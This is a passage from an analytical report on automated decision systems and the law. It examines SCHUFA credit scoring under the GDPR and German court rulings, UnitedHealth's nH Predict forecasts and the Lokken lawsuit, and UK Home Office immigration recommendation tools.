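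In this example the score is accurate and the lender's policy makes commercial sense, yet 94 of the 100 people the lender rejects would have paid. Claiming to be one of the 94 does not help an applicant, because the score already reflects that most of the group would pay.

SCHUFA's claim to expertise is statistical, and German law has reinforced it. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act allowed companies to use credit scores only if the underlying data were demonstrably relevant under a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method". A lender could reasonably take that to mean the method was sound. But a method that predicts group behaviour well can still mislead a lender about a particular applicant.

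### SCHUFA's defence that the lenders decide

A lender refused a loan to the applicant in C-634/21, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which elements it used and how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

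This defence has some support. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa*, the company argues that banks also consider income, spending and assets, and that online shops look at the order's value and whether the customer is new. Phone companies, which compete hard for customers, often accept people with low scores. SCHUFA says its partners call the score a valuable part of their risk assessment, but not the decisive one.

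These are SCHUFA's own claims about its customers, and even if they are true, a low score may be enough for a refusal. A bank may check salary, savings and rent, and turn down some applicants with good scores, while still refusing everyone below a certain score.

A lender that wanted to weigh the score against its other information would also find this difficult because, as the CJEU noted, lenders generally don't have the details of the calculation. If an applicant explains that a missed payment was a bank's mistake, the loan officer cannot tell how much that payment lowered the score. Accepting or ignoring the whole score is easier than correcting it for one known error.

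### The three conditions of Article 22(1)

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU identified three conditions that must all be met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has effects of this kind.

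The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, partly because the law's preamble says a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness could also be a decision.

The automation condition was easily met, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Court applied this condition to SCHUFA's calculation rather than to what the bank did next, so the score can still fall under Article 22(1) even if a loan officer reads every file.

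The CJEU did, however, consider the bank's conduct when assessing the score's effects. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case, had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application if the score is insufficient. On that basis, the CJEU held that the score affected applicants at least significantly. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

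The Court also considered what would happen if the score counted as preparation and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to do so, since it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have that duty but would generally lack the information to explain the score, so an applicant could be left without an explanation. The Court described this as a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 in this way.

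If a score counts as an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract between the person and the company responsible, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. The prohibition applies even if the person does not object.

Section 31 was the only German provision that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, because the section regulated the use of a score but not its calculation. The CJEU left Wiesbaden to decide whether section 31 was compatible with EU law, but warned that if it was not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rules. According to PPC Land, its draft would allow more automated decisions for the performance of contracts, even where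 a human could make them.

### What "draws strongly" leaves to proof

Under the judgment, a credit bureau can't avoid responsibility merely because someone else formally makes the decision. Its responsibility depends on how the lender uses the score. This test is close to asking whether an output is binding in practice, but the Court did not say how heavily the lender must rely on the score or what evidence would show that reliance.

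The finding about refusals "in almost all cases" is equivalent to an acceptance rate for low scores, so it doesn't show how many of those applicants the bank would have refused anyway because of their incomes. One court made the finding in one case, and the CJEU took it as given, so a claimant elsewhere may have to establish the facts again.

The test also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on what its customers do. The same calculation could be a decision when a bank rejects everyone with a low score, but not when a phone company disregards the score. SCHUFA can fairly object that it doesn't control how customers use its scores. But it has contracts with them and can ask how they use the scores, while an applicant often has only a refusal letter.

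Courts may also hesitate to apply the test because doing so could make the scoring illegal. It also lets the applicant demand an explanation, which is a relatively small burden on the bureau. A judge who is reluctant to put an entire industry's legality in doubt has a reason to demand strong proof of reliance, and may then deny applicants that explanation as well.

German courts have been unwilling to ban scoring in general. In July 2025, the Munich appeal court (OLG München, 2025) said it intended to dismiss an appeal by a claimant who wanted to stop a credit bureau's automated scoring. It found no basis for a general ban unless the claimant could point to specific errors or unlawful processing in the individual case.

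### What an explanation must contain

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people subject to such automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. SCHUFA had long relied on a January 2014 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court. According to Blasek, the ruling, made under the older German data protection law, treated the scoring formula, the weighting of its elements and the composition of the comparison groups as trade secrets. In the interview *Kenne kein anderes Land mit so strengem Datenschutz* with the University of Oldenburg, the law professor Jürgen Taeger said that the ruling did not surprise him and that he found the lower courts' reasoning convincing.

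Some secrecy is reasonable, because a competitor could copy a published formula and applicants could adjust their behaviour to improve their scores without becoming any more likely to pay. But if both the comparison group and the weights are secret, applicants can check only whether their recorded data are correct. They cannot tell whether an error affected their score or whether SCHUFA put them in a sensible group.

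The CJEU addressed this conflict on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), the Court requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand, so that they can see which of their data it used and how. Providing a complex formula isn't enough. Showing how different data would have changed the result can help.

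For example, a bureau might tell an applicant that her score was 92% with five credit cards on record and would have been 96% with two. If she closed three of those cards last year, she now knows that her record is wrong and that the error lowered her score. She still doesn't know whether having five cards really makes people less likely to pay. This kind of explanation helps applicants find errors in their data but does little to reveal errors in the model.

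Under the Court's approach, a trade secret doesn't justify a blanket refusal to explain. If an explanation would reveal protected information, a data protection authority or a court must weigh the company's interests against the applicant's. This is better for applicants than a rule that always protects secrecy, but it makes them dependent on someone else's assessment. An authority might look at the weights and decide that they should stay secret, and the applicant would have to trust that the authority understood them.

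### Four claimants who wanted to know the weights

Four people who had asked SCHUFA about their scores in 2023 took these questions to the BGH. SCHUFA had sent each of them a letter listing the data it held on them and the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months. Rijo reports that the letters also gave the probability of payment and risk ratings for each type of data. The four considered this inadequate and sued.

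The regional courts dismissed the claims, but in October 2025 the appeal court in Dresden partly sided with the claimants. It ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weighting of the most important criteria. As ZDFheute explains, the Dresden judges thought people must be able to check whether a score is plausible and free of errors, even if they cannot recalculate it. SCHUFA appealed, pointing to other appeal courts that had decided differently.

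At the hearing in June 2026, the claimants' lawyer, Axel Rinkler, argued that an explanation has a preventive function because people could use it to correct mistakes before a bank turns them down (dpa-AFX, *Bundesgerichtshof prüft Transparenz beim Schufa-Score*). This is a strong practical argument, since correcting a score after a refusal does not bring back a flat already let to someone else.

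On 21 October 2026, in cases I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25, the BGH set aside the Dresden judgments as far as they went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back. The Dresden court had not established whether any third party had relied on the scores in deciding whether to enter into or end a contract with the claimants. The BGH held that, without such a finding, SCHUFA could not be ordered to give this kind of explanation.

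But it made that finding much easier to obtain. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), claimants must in principle prove that the score was decisive, but they get "considerable" relief from that burden. If they show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, the court presumes that the score was decisive. Rijo reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers.

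Suppose a woman applies for a loan on 3 May, and her SCHUFA records show that the bank received her score that day. The bank refuses the loan on 5 May. Under the BGH's rule, she doesn't need the bank's internal guidelines or a statement from the loan officer. SCHUFA can still rebut the presumption, perhaps with evidence that the bank refused because her income was too low, but SCHUFA then has the difficulty of finding out how the bank decided.

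This is a sensible way to allocate the burden of proof. Under a strict rule, applicants would need evidence that only lenders have, which would bring back the gap that the CJEU wanted to close. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since banks refuse people for many reasons, but the only consequence is that SCHUFA explains a score that made no difference.

The test should arguably also require some connection to a real decision, because Article 22(1) is about decisions and a score that nobody used has not affected one. In a case before Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a company questioned whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision.

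### What SCHUFA must explain, and to whom

SCHUFA welcomed the outcome as confirmation of its practice, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). Although SCHUFA won, the BGH found that the 2023 letters did not explain the calculation adequately, and it rejected the company's general argument that explaining the weights would reveal a protected algorithm. Rijo reports that if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed those ratings against each other. In 2014, the same court had treated the weighting as a trade secret.

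The four claimants do not yet know whether they will get such an explanation. The Dresden court must examine each score separately, and the claimants must rewrite the two requests that the BGH found too vague.

Consumers may have particular trouble with the base score, which SCHUFA calculates only for people who ask about themselves. The BGH questioned whether the right to an explanation covers this score. That doubt follows from the "draws strongly" test, because a lender cannot rely on a score it never receives. But people may know the base score best, and they could spend years trying to understand it even though no bank has used it.

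Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, argues in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that the requirement to show harm first gradually erodes the right to information. Hubrig (2026) makes a similar complaint in her title, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts").

The criticism is strongest for people who have acted on a low score without ever being refused. Someone who sees a poor score and decides not to apply for a mortgage has suffered a loss but has no refusal to show a court. The same is true of a tenant who stays in an unsuitable flat because he expects landlords to reject him. The more people trust the score, the less likely they are to apply and get the refusal they would need to challenge it.

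A new German law removes this obstacle for credit scores. From 20 November 2026, credit bureaus must disclose on request all scores they calculated in the previous twelve months, the data they used and the most influential criteria. People do not have to show any disadvantage first, according to Reuters. The law gives Rinkler's clients much of the preventive information they wanted, although a list of those criteria may still fall short of the account of weights that the BGH described.

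Hubrig warns against dismissing the BGH's rulings as outdated because of such changes. She has a point, because the judges were interpreting the GDPR, which also applies to automated decisions outside credit. People who want another kind of score explained may have no special law to help them and may still have to show that the score harmed them.

### A score that people can read

SCHUFA introduced a new score on 17 March 2026 and plans to abolish the old ones by the end of 2028. The new score awards points for twelve criteria, such as the age of a person's oldest credit card and whether they have missed payments. It runs from 100 to 999, and anyone with at least 779 points is in the top class. Those who would fall below 100 are rated "insufficient" and get no score. According to ZDFheute, SCHUFA says this goes further than the new law requires.

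A list of points is a clear improvement on a percentage from an unknown formula, because it can show applicants where they lost points before any lender has refused them. How much the list helps them contest the result depends on what is wrong.

| What the applicant disputes | What the list of points offers | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| A record is false, such as a missed payment that never happened | Shows which criterion the error affects | The bureau or the company that reported it |
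| The data are true but misleading, such as a new card after a change of bank | Shows the lost points, but there is no error to correct | The lender, by making an exception |
| A criterion counts for too much | Shows the points, but not whether they predict payment | The bureau, a regulator or a court |
| The lender's minimum score is too high | Nothing | The lender |

The new format is most useful for challenging false records, but someone must still investigate the complaint and have the power to correct the entry. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, vzbv demands that credit bureaus act as the central contact for people with problems and employ enough staff to answer them. In June 2026, three months after the new score launched, vzbv reported on complaints about how transparent and understandable it is.

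True information can also be unfair to use, for instance when it is old. German courts are still working out how long SCHUFA may store records of late payments that people have since settled. heise online's *Credit data storage* reports a BGH ruling that the storage period depends on the source of the information and possibly on special circumstances. An applicant who can read the score may see that an old debt is lowering it, but needs a rule limiting storage to get the record removed.

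It is even harder to dispute whether a criterion deserves its points. An applicant whose oldest credit card is a year old might argue that the card's age has nothing to do with his reliability. SCHUFA can answer that people with new cards have, on average, paid less reliably. He would need payment data on thousands of other people to refute that. Lawmakers can settle some of these disputes for everyone by excluding a type of data. A draft of the German reform excluded address data, over the objections of the digital industry association Bitkom (2026).

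For many applicants, the best argument for a loan is something the score doesn't include. A nurse who moved to Germany last year may have a permanent job, substantial savings and a short credit history. SCHUFA has no data on her salary, but it has recorded her credit history correctly, so she has no error to report. Her score may be exactly what the twelve criteria produce. Only the bank can take her salary into account, and it will do so only if its staff are allowed to lend to someone whose score is too low.

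## The nH Predict forecast and the end of insurance cover

While a SCHUFA score can stop people from getting a loan, a forecast in American health insurance may help end cover for care a patient is already receiving.

Medicare is the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits under contract with the government. It had 33 million members in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). UnitedHealth Group is one of the two largest of these insurers. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after a hospital stay, including in skilled nursing facilities, where patients get daily nursing or rehabilitation. naviHealth's staff use a forecasting tool called nH Predict.

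### From the forecast to the notice

UnitedHealth Group, which uses nH Predict, gives the fullest public description of the tool in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in the facility, how much therapy they will have there and how far they will recover. It also estimates how much help they will need after discharge, how likely they are to return to hospital and where similar patients went next. The facility, naviHealth's care coordinators, the patient and the family can receive this information.

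On UnitedHealth's account, cover ends through these steps:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, sets a date for reviewing the patient's stay. nH Predict helps with the choice of date, but the coordinator is responsible for it.
2. When the date comes, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the facility.
3. The coordinator either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a licensed physician. Coordinators cannot deny cover themselves.
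4. The medical director decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria.
5. If not, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the date on which cover ends.

Medicare's main criterion for covering a stay in a skilled nursing facility is whether the patient needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only such a facility can provide. The forecast is based instead on how long similar patients stayed. A patient with a forecast of 17 days may be ready to go home on day 10 or may still need daily skilled care on day 18.

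Past patients' stays may also be a poor guide to how long patients need care. The HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that the tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others. If some of those patients left care because their insurers stopped paying, and the tool doesn't adjust for this, it will forecast shorter stays than people needed to recover.

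### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict makes decisions about cover. It says that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care, and that only medical directors deny care, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast. The company describes the tool as a way to prepare for discharge. A coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will leave can arrange home care, order safety equipment or look for somewhere else for them to live.

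According to the company, about 122 medical directors now work for naviHealth, and new ones train for eight to twelve weeks. It says care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation (the approval of care before it begins) in May 2023, and that medical directors never relied on it to deny such requests. It also says naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals.

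A forecast can help a family plan for a relative's return home without affecting the relative's cover. UnitedHealth states that medical directors do not rely on the forecast, but they may still see it. The experiments with clinicians described earlier suggest that seeing wrong advice can be enough to influence a physician.

The forecast could also affect cover without any physician seeing it, because it helps set the review dates. Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, and medical directors wrongly end cover in one of every 20 such cases referred to them. If the coordinator refers the case twice during the stay, the patient has about a 10% chance of losing cover too early, assuming the mistakes are independent. With six referrals, the chance is about 26%. A short forecast could therefore shorten the patient's cover by leading the coordinator to review the stay earlier and more often, even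 if every medical director decides as UnitedHealth describes.

### When staff must match the forecast

Critics say naviHealth gave its staff a strong reason to follow the tool. The health news outlet STAT published an investigative series about the company in 2023, according to the Medicare Rights Center. HEALTH CARE un-covered, which credits STAT with exposing the algorithm, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast number of days. Staff who missed the target reportedly risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor said. No court has ruled on these press findings.

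One per cent of a 17-day forecast is about four hours. Nobody could be that precise with every patient, so such a target would presumably apply to an average. Even then, it would be very hard to meet through good decisions alone. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. If a coordinator's 20 patients all left exactly when they should, their average stay would be within 1% of the forecast only about 8% of the time. With 400 patients, it would be within 1% about a third of the time.

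To meet the target reliably, a coordinator would have to bring stays closer to the forecast. If the average is too high, the only stays left to shorten are those of patients still in the facility, some of whom are there because they are recovering slowly. A forecast that was accurate for the group would then become a limit for patients who need more time than most. Coordinators cannot deny cover, but they can schedule an early review and refer the case.

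Insurers have a legitimate reason to monitor how long people stay. A facility may earn more from a longer stay, and AHIP, the insurers' association, points to wide variations in the cost and quality of this kind of care. But a target tied to the forecast does not distinguish unnecessary days from necessary ones. It also gives staff a reason to follow the forecast whether or not they believe it. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors had a similar effect.

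### The Senate's finding about denials

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers denied care after hospital stays. An *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites the report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

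The rise in the denial rate doesn't show how much of the change was due to nH Predict. When UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's services in July 2019, it also took on naviHealth's staff, training and procedures, any of which could have raised the rate. To isolate the tool's effect, investigators would need to compare similar patients whose coordinators did and did not use it, or find records showing how the forecast changed particular decisions.

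### The duty to look at the individual patient

A federal rule that took effect in June 2023, and applies to cover from 2024 onwards, limits how insurers may use such forecasts. According to KFF, Medicare Advantage insurers must follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, and their prior authorisation requirements cannot make cover more restrictive. The rule also requires insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has told insurers that an algorithm may help predict a length of stay but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending care.

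The rule prohibits insurers from relying solely on the forecast, but they may still consult it. Violations are hard to prove because a physician who starts from the patient's records could write the same denial as one who starts from the forecast and then looks for supporting entries in the records.

### Why only the contract claims survived

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict. They allege that the company used the tool in place of physicians and that its "generic recommendations"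 did not account for patients' individual needs, as *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage* reports.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Deciding them would have required him to determine whether patients were entitled to more benefits or whether the clinical decisions were reasonable. He allowed two claims to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. To decide these, the court only has to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it promised in its insurance documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims covered only breaches of those terms.

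The case therefore concerns who made the decisions, and the court will not rule on whether those decisions were medically right. If a physician actually made the decision, the plaintiffs could lose even if it was wrong. They also cannot simply ask the court to enforce the federal duty to consider the individual patient.

The wording of the promise may help UnitedHealth too, since nurses and therapists working as coordinators could well count as clinical services staff. The plaintiffs would then have to show that a forecast can take the place of staff who formally remain in charge. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the SCHUFA case by asking whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Minnesota court has no such test and must rely on the wording of an insurance contract.

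### What UnitedHealth had to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the evidence it had to provide mainly to how naviHealth had used nH Predict for patients in skilled nursing facilities. On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered it to hand over much more than that, but refused some of the plaintiffs' requests. The main results were:

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must hand over | What it may withhold |
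|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, who developed it, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions | Its source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Policies | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since 2017 | Policies for types of facility where naviHealth does not use the tool |
| Staff | Documents on evaluation, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
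| Money | Documents on savings it expected on care after hospital stays, including from buying naviHealth | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Records of its AI Review Board, and of government investigations into AI in these decisions | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

Elkins found that the source code and data were not relevant to the contract claims. That seems right, because the code could show how the tool calculates a forecast of 17 days but not what a coordinator did with the number. Staff evaluations are far more likely to show whether naviHealth punished employees for departing from a forecast. However, the refusal leaves the plaintiffs without the data, so they cannot easily check whether the forecasts are too short for certain patients, or whether the tool was trained on stays that insurers had cut short.

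Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, reports that UnitedHealth asked for 30 more days to produce the documents because of the volume and complexity of the records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) then gave the company a further short extension.

The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) sets out the theory that members overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that this defence came more than a year after the deadline.

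At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action. No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians, which Elkins described as a question for later in the case.

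### Two days to appeal

A patient who is about to lose cover has little time to appeal. Under federal rules, the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage must reach the patient at least two days before cover ends. The patient can then request a fast-track appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body that reviews these decisions for Medicare. The request is usually due by noon on the day before cover ends, and the decision normally comes by the end date. A patient who gets the notice on Monday, with cover ending on Wednesday, therefore has until noon on Tuesday to appeal. Patients who miss the deadline can still appeal, but the process may be slower.

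A patient who stays after the end date and loses the appeal generally has to pay for the extra days. As a rough guide to the cost, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that families in the named *Lokken* cases paid around $220,000 in total.

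Leaving avoids the bill, but the patient may miss rehabilitation when it would help most, and a later ruling cannot fully make up for this. Patients making this choice may be ill, confused or in pain, and their relatives have often never heard of the appeals body. Many will go home without agreeing that they are ready.

A successful appeal restores cover, but the insurer continues its periodic reviews and can issue another notice after any of them. The family may then have to appeal again within the same short deadline.

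### What a high reversal rate proves

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation. KFF found that patients or their providers appealed only 11.5% of these denials, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

KFF's later analysis of 2025 data found that insurers reversed 67% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed, according to *Where prior authorization stands* from Becker's. This doesn't necessarily mean that appeals became less successful, because the new figures come from disclosures by 14 companies, as LeadingAge explains, while the 2024 figures come from data that insurers had to submit to CMS.

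Neither percentage is an error rate for all denials. For example, if patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and insurers reverse 80, the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere between 8% and 98%, even assuming that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The lower figure counts only the 80 reversed denials as wrong, and the upper figure adds all 900 that patients didn't appeal.

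More generally, let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. The share of wrong denials then lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both limits but does not narrow the range.

This also applies to the claim, common on social media, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two.

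| Source and denials covered | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF: all Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Plaintiffs' allegation about nH Predict, reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to 99.98% |

Even if the complaint's figures are correct, we can learn almost nothing from them about how often the denials were wrong. We can't assume that the success rate among people who appealed would hold for everyone else. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the remaining denials would be wrong less often. But the sickest patients may find it hardest to appeal, and their denials could be wrong more often. Checking a random sample of unappealed denials would help to settle this.

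The calculation also depends on appeal decisions being correct, which they may not be. KFF notes that some requests may have lacked documents that the provider supplied later. In those cases, a reversal would not mean that the first reviewer had misread the file. But a patient who did not appeal would still have gone without cover for care they may have needed, because a document was missing.

### Nearly every appeal succeeds

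The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. Because the other 82% were not appealed, between 17% and 99% of all the denials could have been wrong. naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed.

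UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the denials that its members appealed, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals and largely drove the overall reversal rate. But the other insurers must still have reversed a little over 90% of theirs to produce an average of 95%, so the problem isn't confined to one company.

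The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed. AHIP responded that the findings did not account for the reasons for denials, including missing documents and other administrative problems. Such problems could explain many reversals. But if missing documents explain most of them, insurers could presumably prevent many denials by asking for the documents first.

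If an insurer reverses almost every denial that someone contests, its denials stand mainly for people who do not contest them, which is a serious problem with or without software. But these figures are not evidence about nH Predict, because they concern requests to enter a facility. The *Lokken* plaintiffs complain mostly about cover that ended during a stay, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for admission requests more than a year earlier.

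### Medicare's own test of automated review

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, or approval in advance. It completed about 628,000 prior authorisation reviews in fiscal year 2024, compared with nearly 53 million in Medicare Advantage in calendar year 2024. On 1 January 2026, CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. KFF reports that WISeR tests the use of artificial intelligence and other technology in prior authorisation for selected services, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implants that stimulate nerves. KFF's list of these services does not include stays in skilled nursing facilities.

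Patients in traditional Medicare have been even less likely to appeal than those in Medicare Advantage. In 2022, they or their providers appealed 6.4% of denials, and 28.7% of the appeals succeeded. That success rate is much lower than in Medicare Advantage, but because so few denials were appealed, anywhere from 2% to 95% of all denials could have been wrong. CMS reported appeals differently in 2023 and 2024, and KFF did not calculate comparable rates for those years, so there is no recent baseline for judging whether WISeR's reviewers make more mistakes than earlier reviewers did.

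## Home Office recommendation tools that are easier to accept than to reject

The Home Office, the UK government department responsible for immigration, uses software to recommend action in migrants' cases. The migrants may never learn of the recommendations, whereas American patients about to lose their insurance cover at least get a notice and a deadline for appealing.

One Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), searches the department's records for cases that may be ready for some action, recommends the action and lists the results in order of priority. Another, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), is for people on immigration bail, who live outside detention under conditions that can include wearing a GPS ankle tag.

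According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, staff use EMRT in quarterly reviews of whether GPS tracking is still appropriate. The tool recommends either keeping the tag or moving the person to a device that isn't fitted to the body but requires them to submit biometric information several times a day. It also uses a "harm score" to determine the minimum time someone will wear a tag. The score may matter more than the recommendations, because if the minimum is a year, the first three reviews take place before it ends, when reviewers presumably have little reason to consider removing the tag.

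Home Office staff used EMRT in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. The campaign group Privacy International estimates that the two tools have probably produced recommendations about tens of thousands of people.

### Written rules instead of a trained model

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in the UK, that IPIC applies "business rules" written by staff within the department (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Each rule includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions, and managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities. The Home Office says the tool "is not trained". Nothing in Computer Weekly's description of EMRT suggests that it learns from data either.

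The actual rules are largely secret, but a hypothetical one might recommend considering removal from the UK for anyone with no permission to stay, no open application and a valid passport on file. A clerk could apply this rule by hand, and it doesn't predict anything. Caseworkers still have a reason to defer to it, because the department wrote it and the recommendation therefore looks like what their employer wants. Official endorsement gave the Polish profiling software its authority in the same way.

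A correct rule can also produce a wrong recommendation if the record is inaccurate. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* refers to thousands of cases in which people were listed with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. If someone's record leaves out an open application, the invented rule will select that person, and a caseworker who checks the recommendation against the same record will not find the error.

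The Home Office checks its data and rules once a year by taking a random sample from a rule or feature. This could reveal a badly written rule, but it would easily miss occasional mistakes. If a rule were wrong about 1% of the people it selected and staff checked 50 of them, they would have about a 40% chance of finding any mistakes.

### What a caseworker has to do

When IPIC makes a recommendation, a member of staff accepts it if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not. Privacy International obtained training materials through freedom of information requests and found that the two choices have different requirements:

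| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The action is appropriate | The action is not appropriate |
| Written explanation | Not required | Required |
| Time allowed for changing the choice | Shorter | Longer |

The Home Office points out that after accepting a recommendation, staff must still enter the action in the main casework system. Accepting could therefore take longer overall than rejecting, especially if the same person does both steps. But entering an action is routine, while rejecting a recommendation requires someone to explain why it was wrong.

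A rough calculation shows how much having to explain rejections might matter. Suppose a caseworker has 420 minutes for 60 recommendations. Accepting one at a glance takes a minute, checking the file properly takes ten, and explaining a rejection takes another five. Suppose also that one in five recommendations is wrong and that a proper check always reveals the error.

With unlimited time, the caseworker would check all 60 recommendations and reject 12. With 420 minutes and no explanations to write, the caseworker could check 40 and would reject eight. If each rejection needs an explanation, the caseworker could check only 36 and would reject about seven. In this example, four wrong recommendations get through because time is short, and about one more gets through because rejections must be explained.

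The example assumes that caseworkers reject every wrong recommendation they find, but in practice they may often be unsure whether a recommendation is wrong. A caseworker who thinks it probably is may still accept it if rejecting it requires a written justification that a manager could later question, and accepting it does not. The harbour master who had to justify keeping the port open against the forecast was in a similar position.

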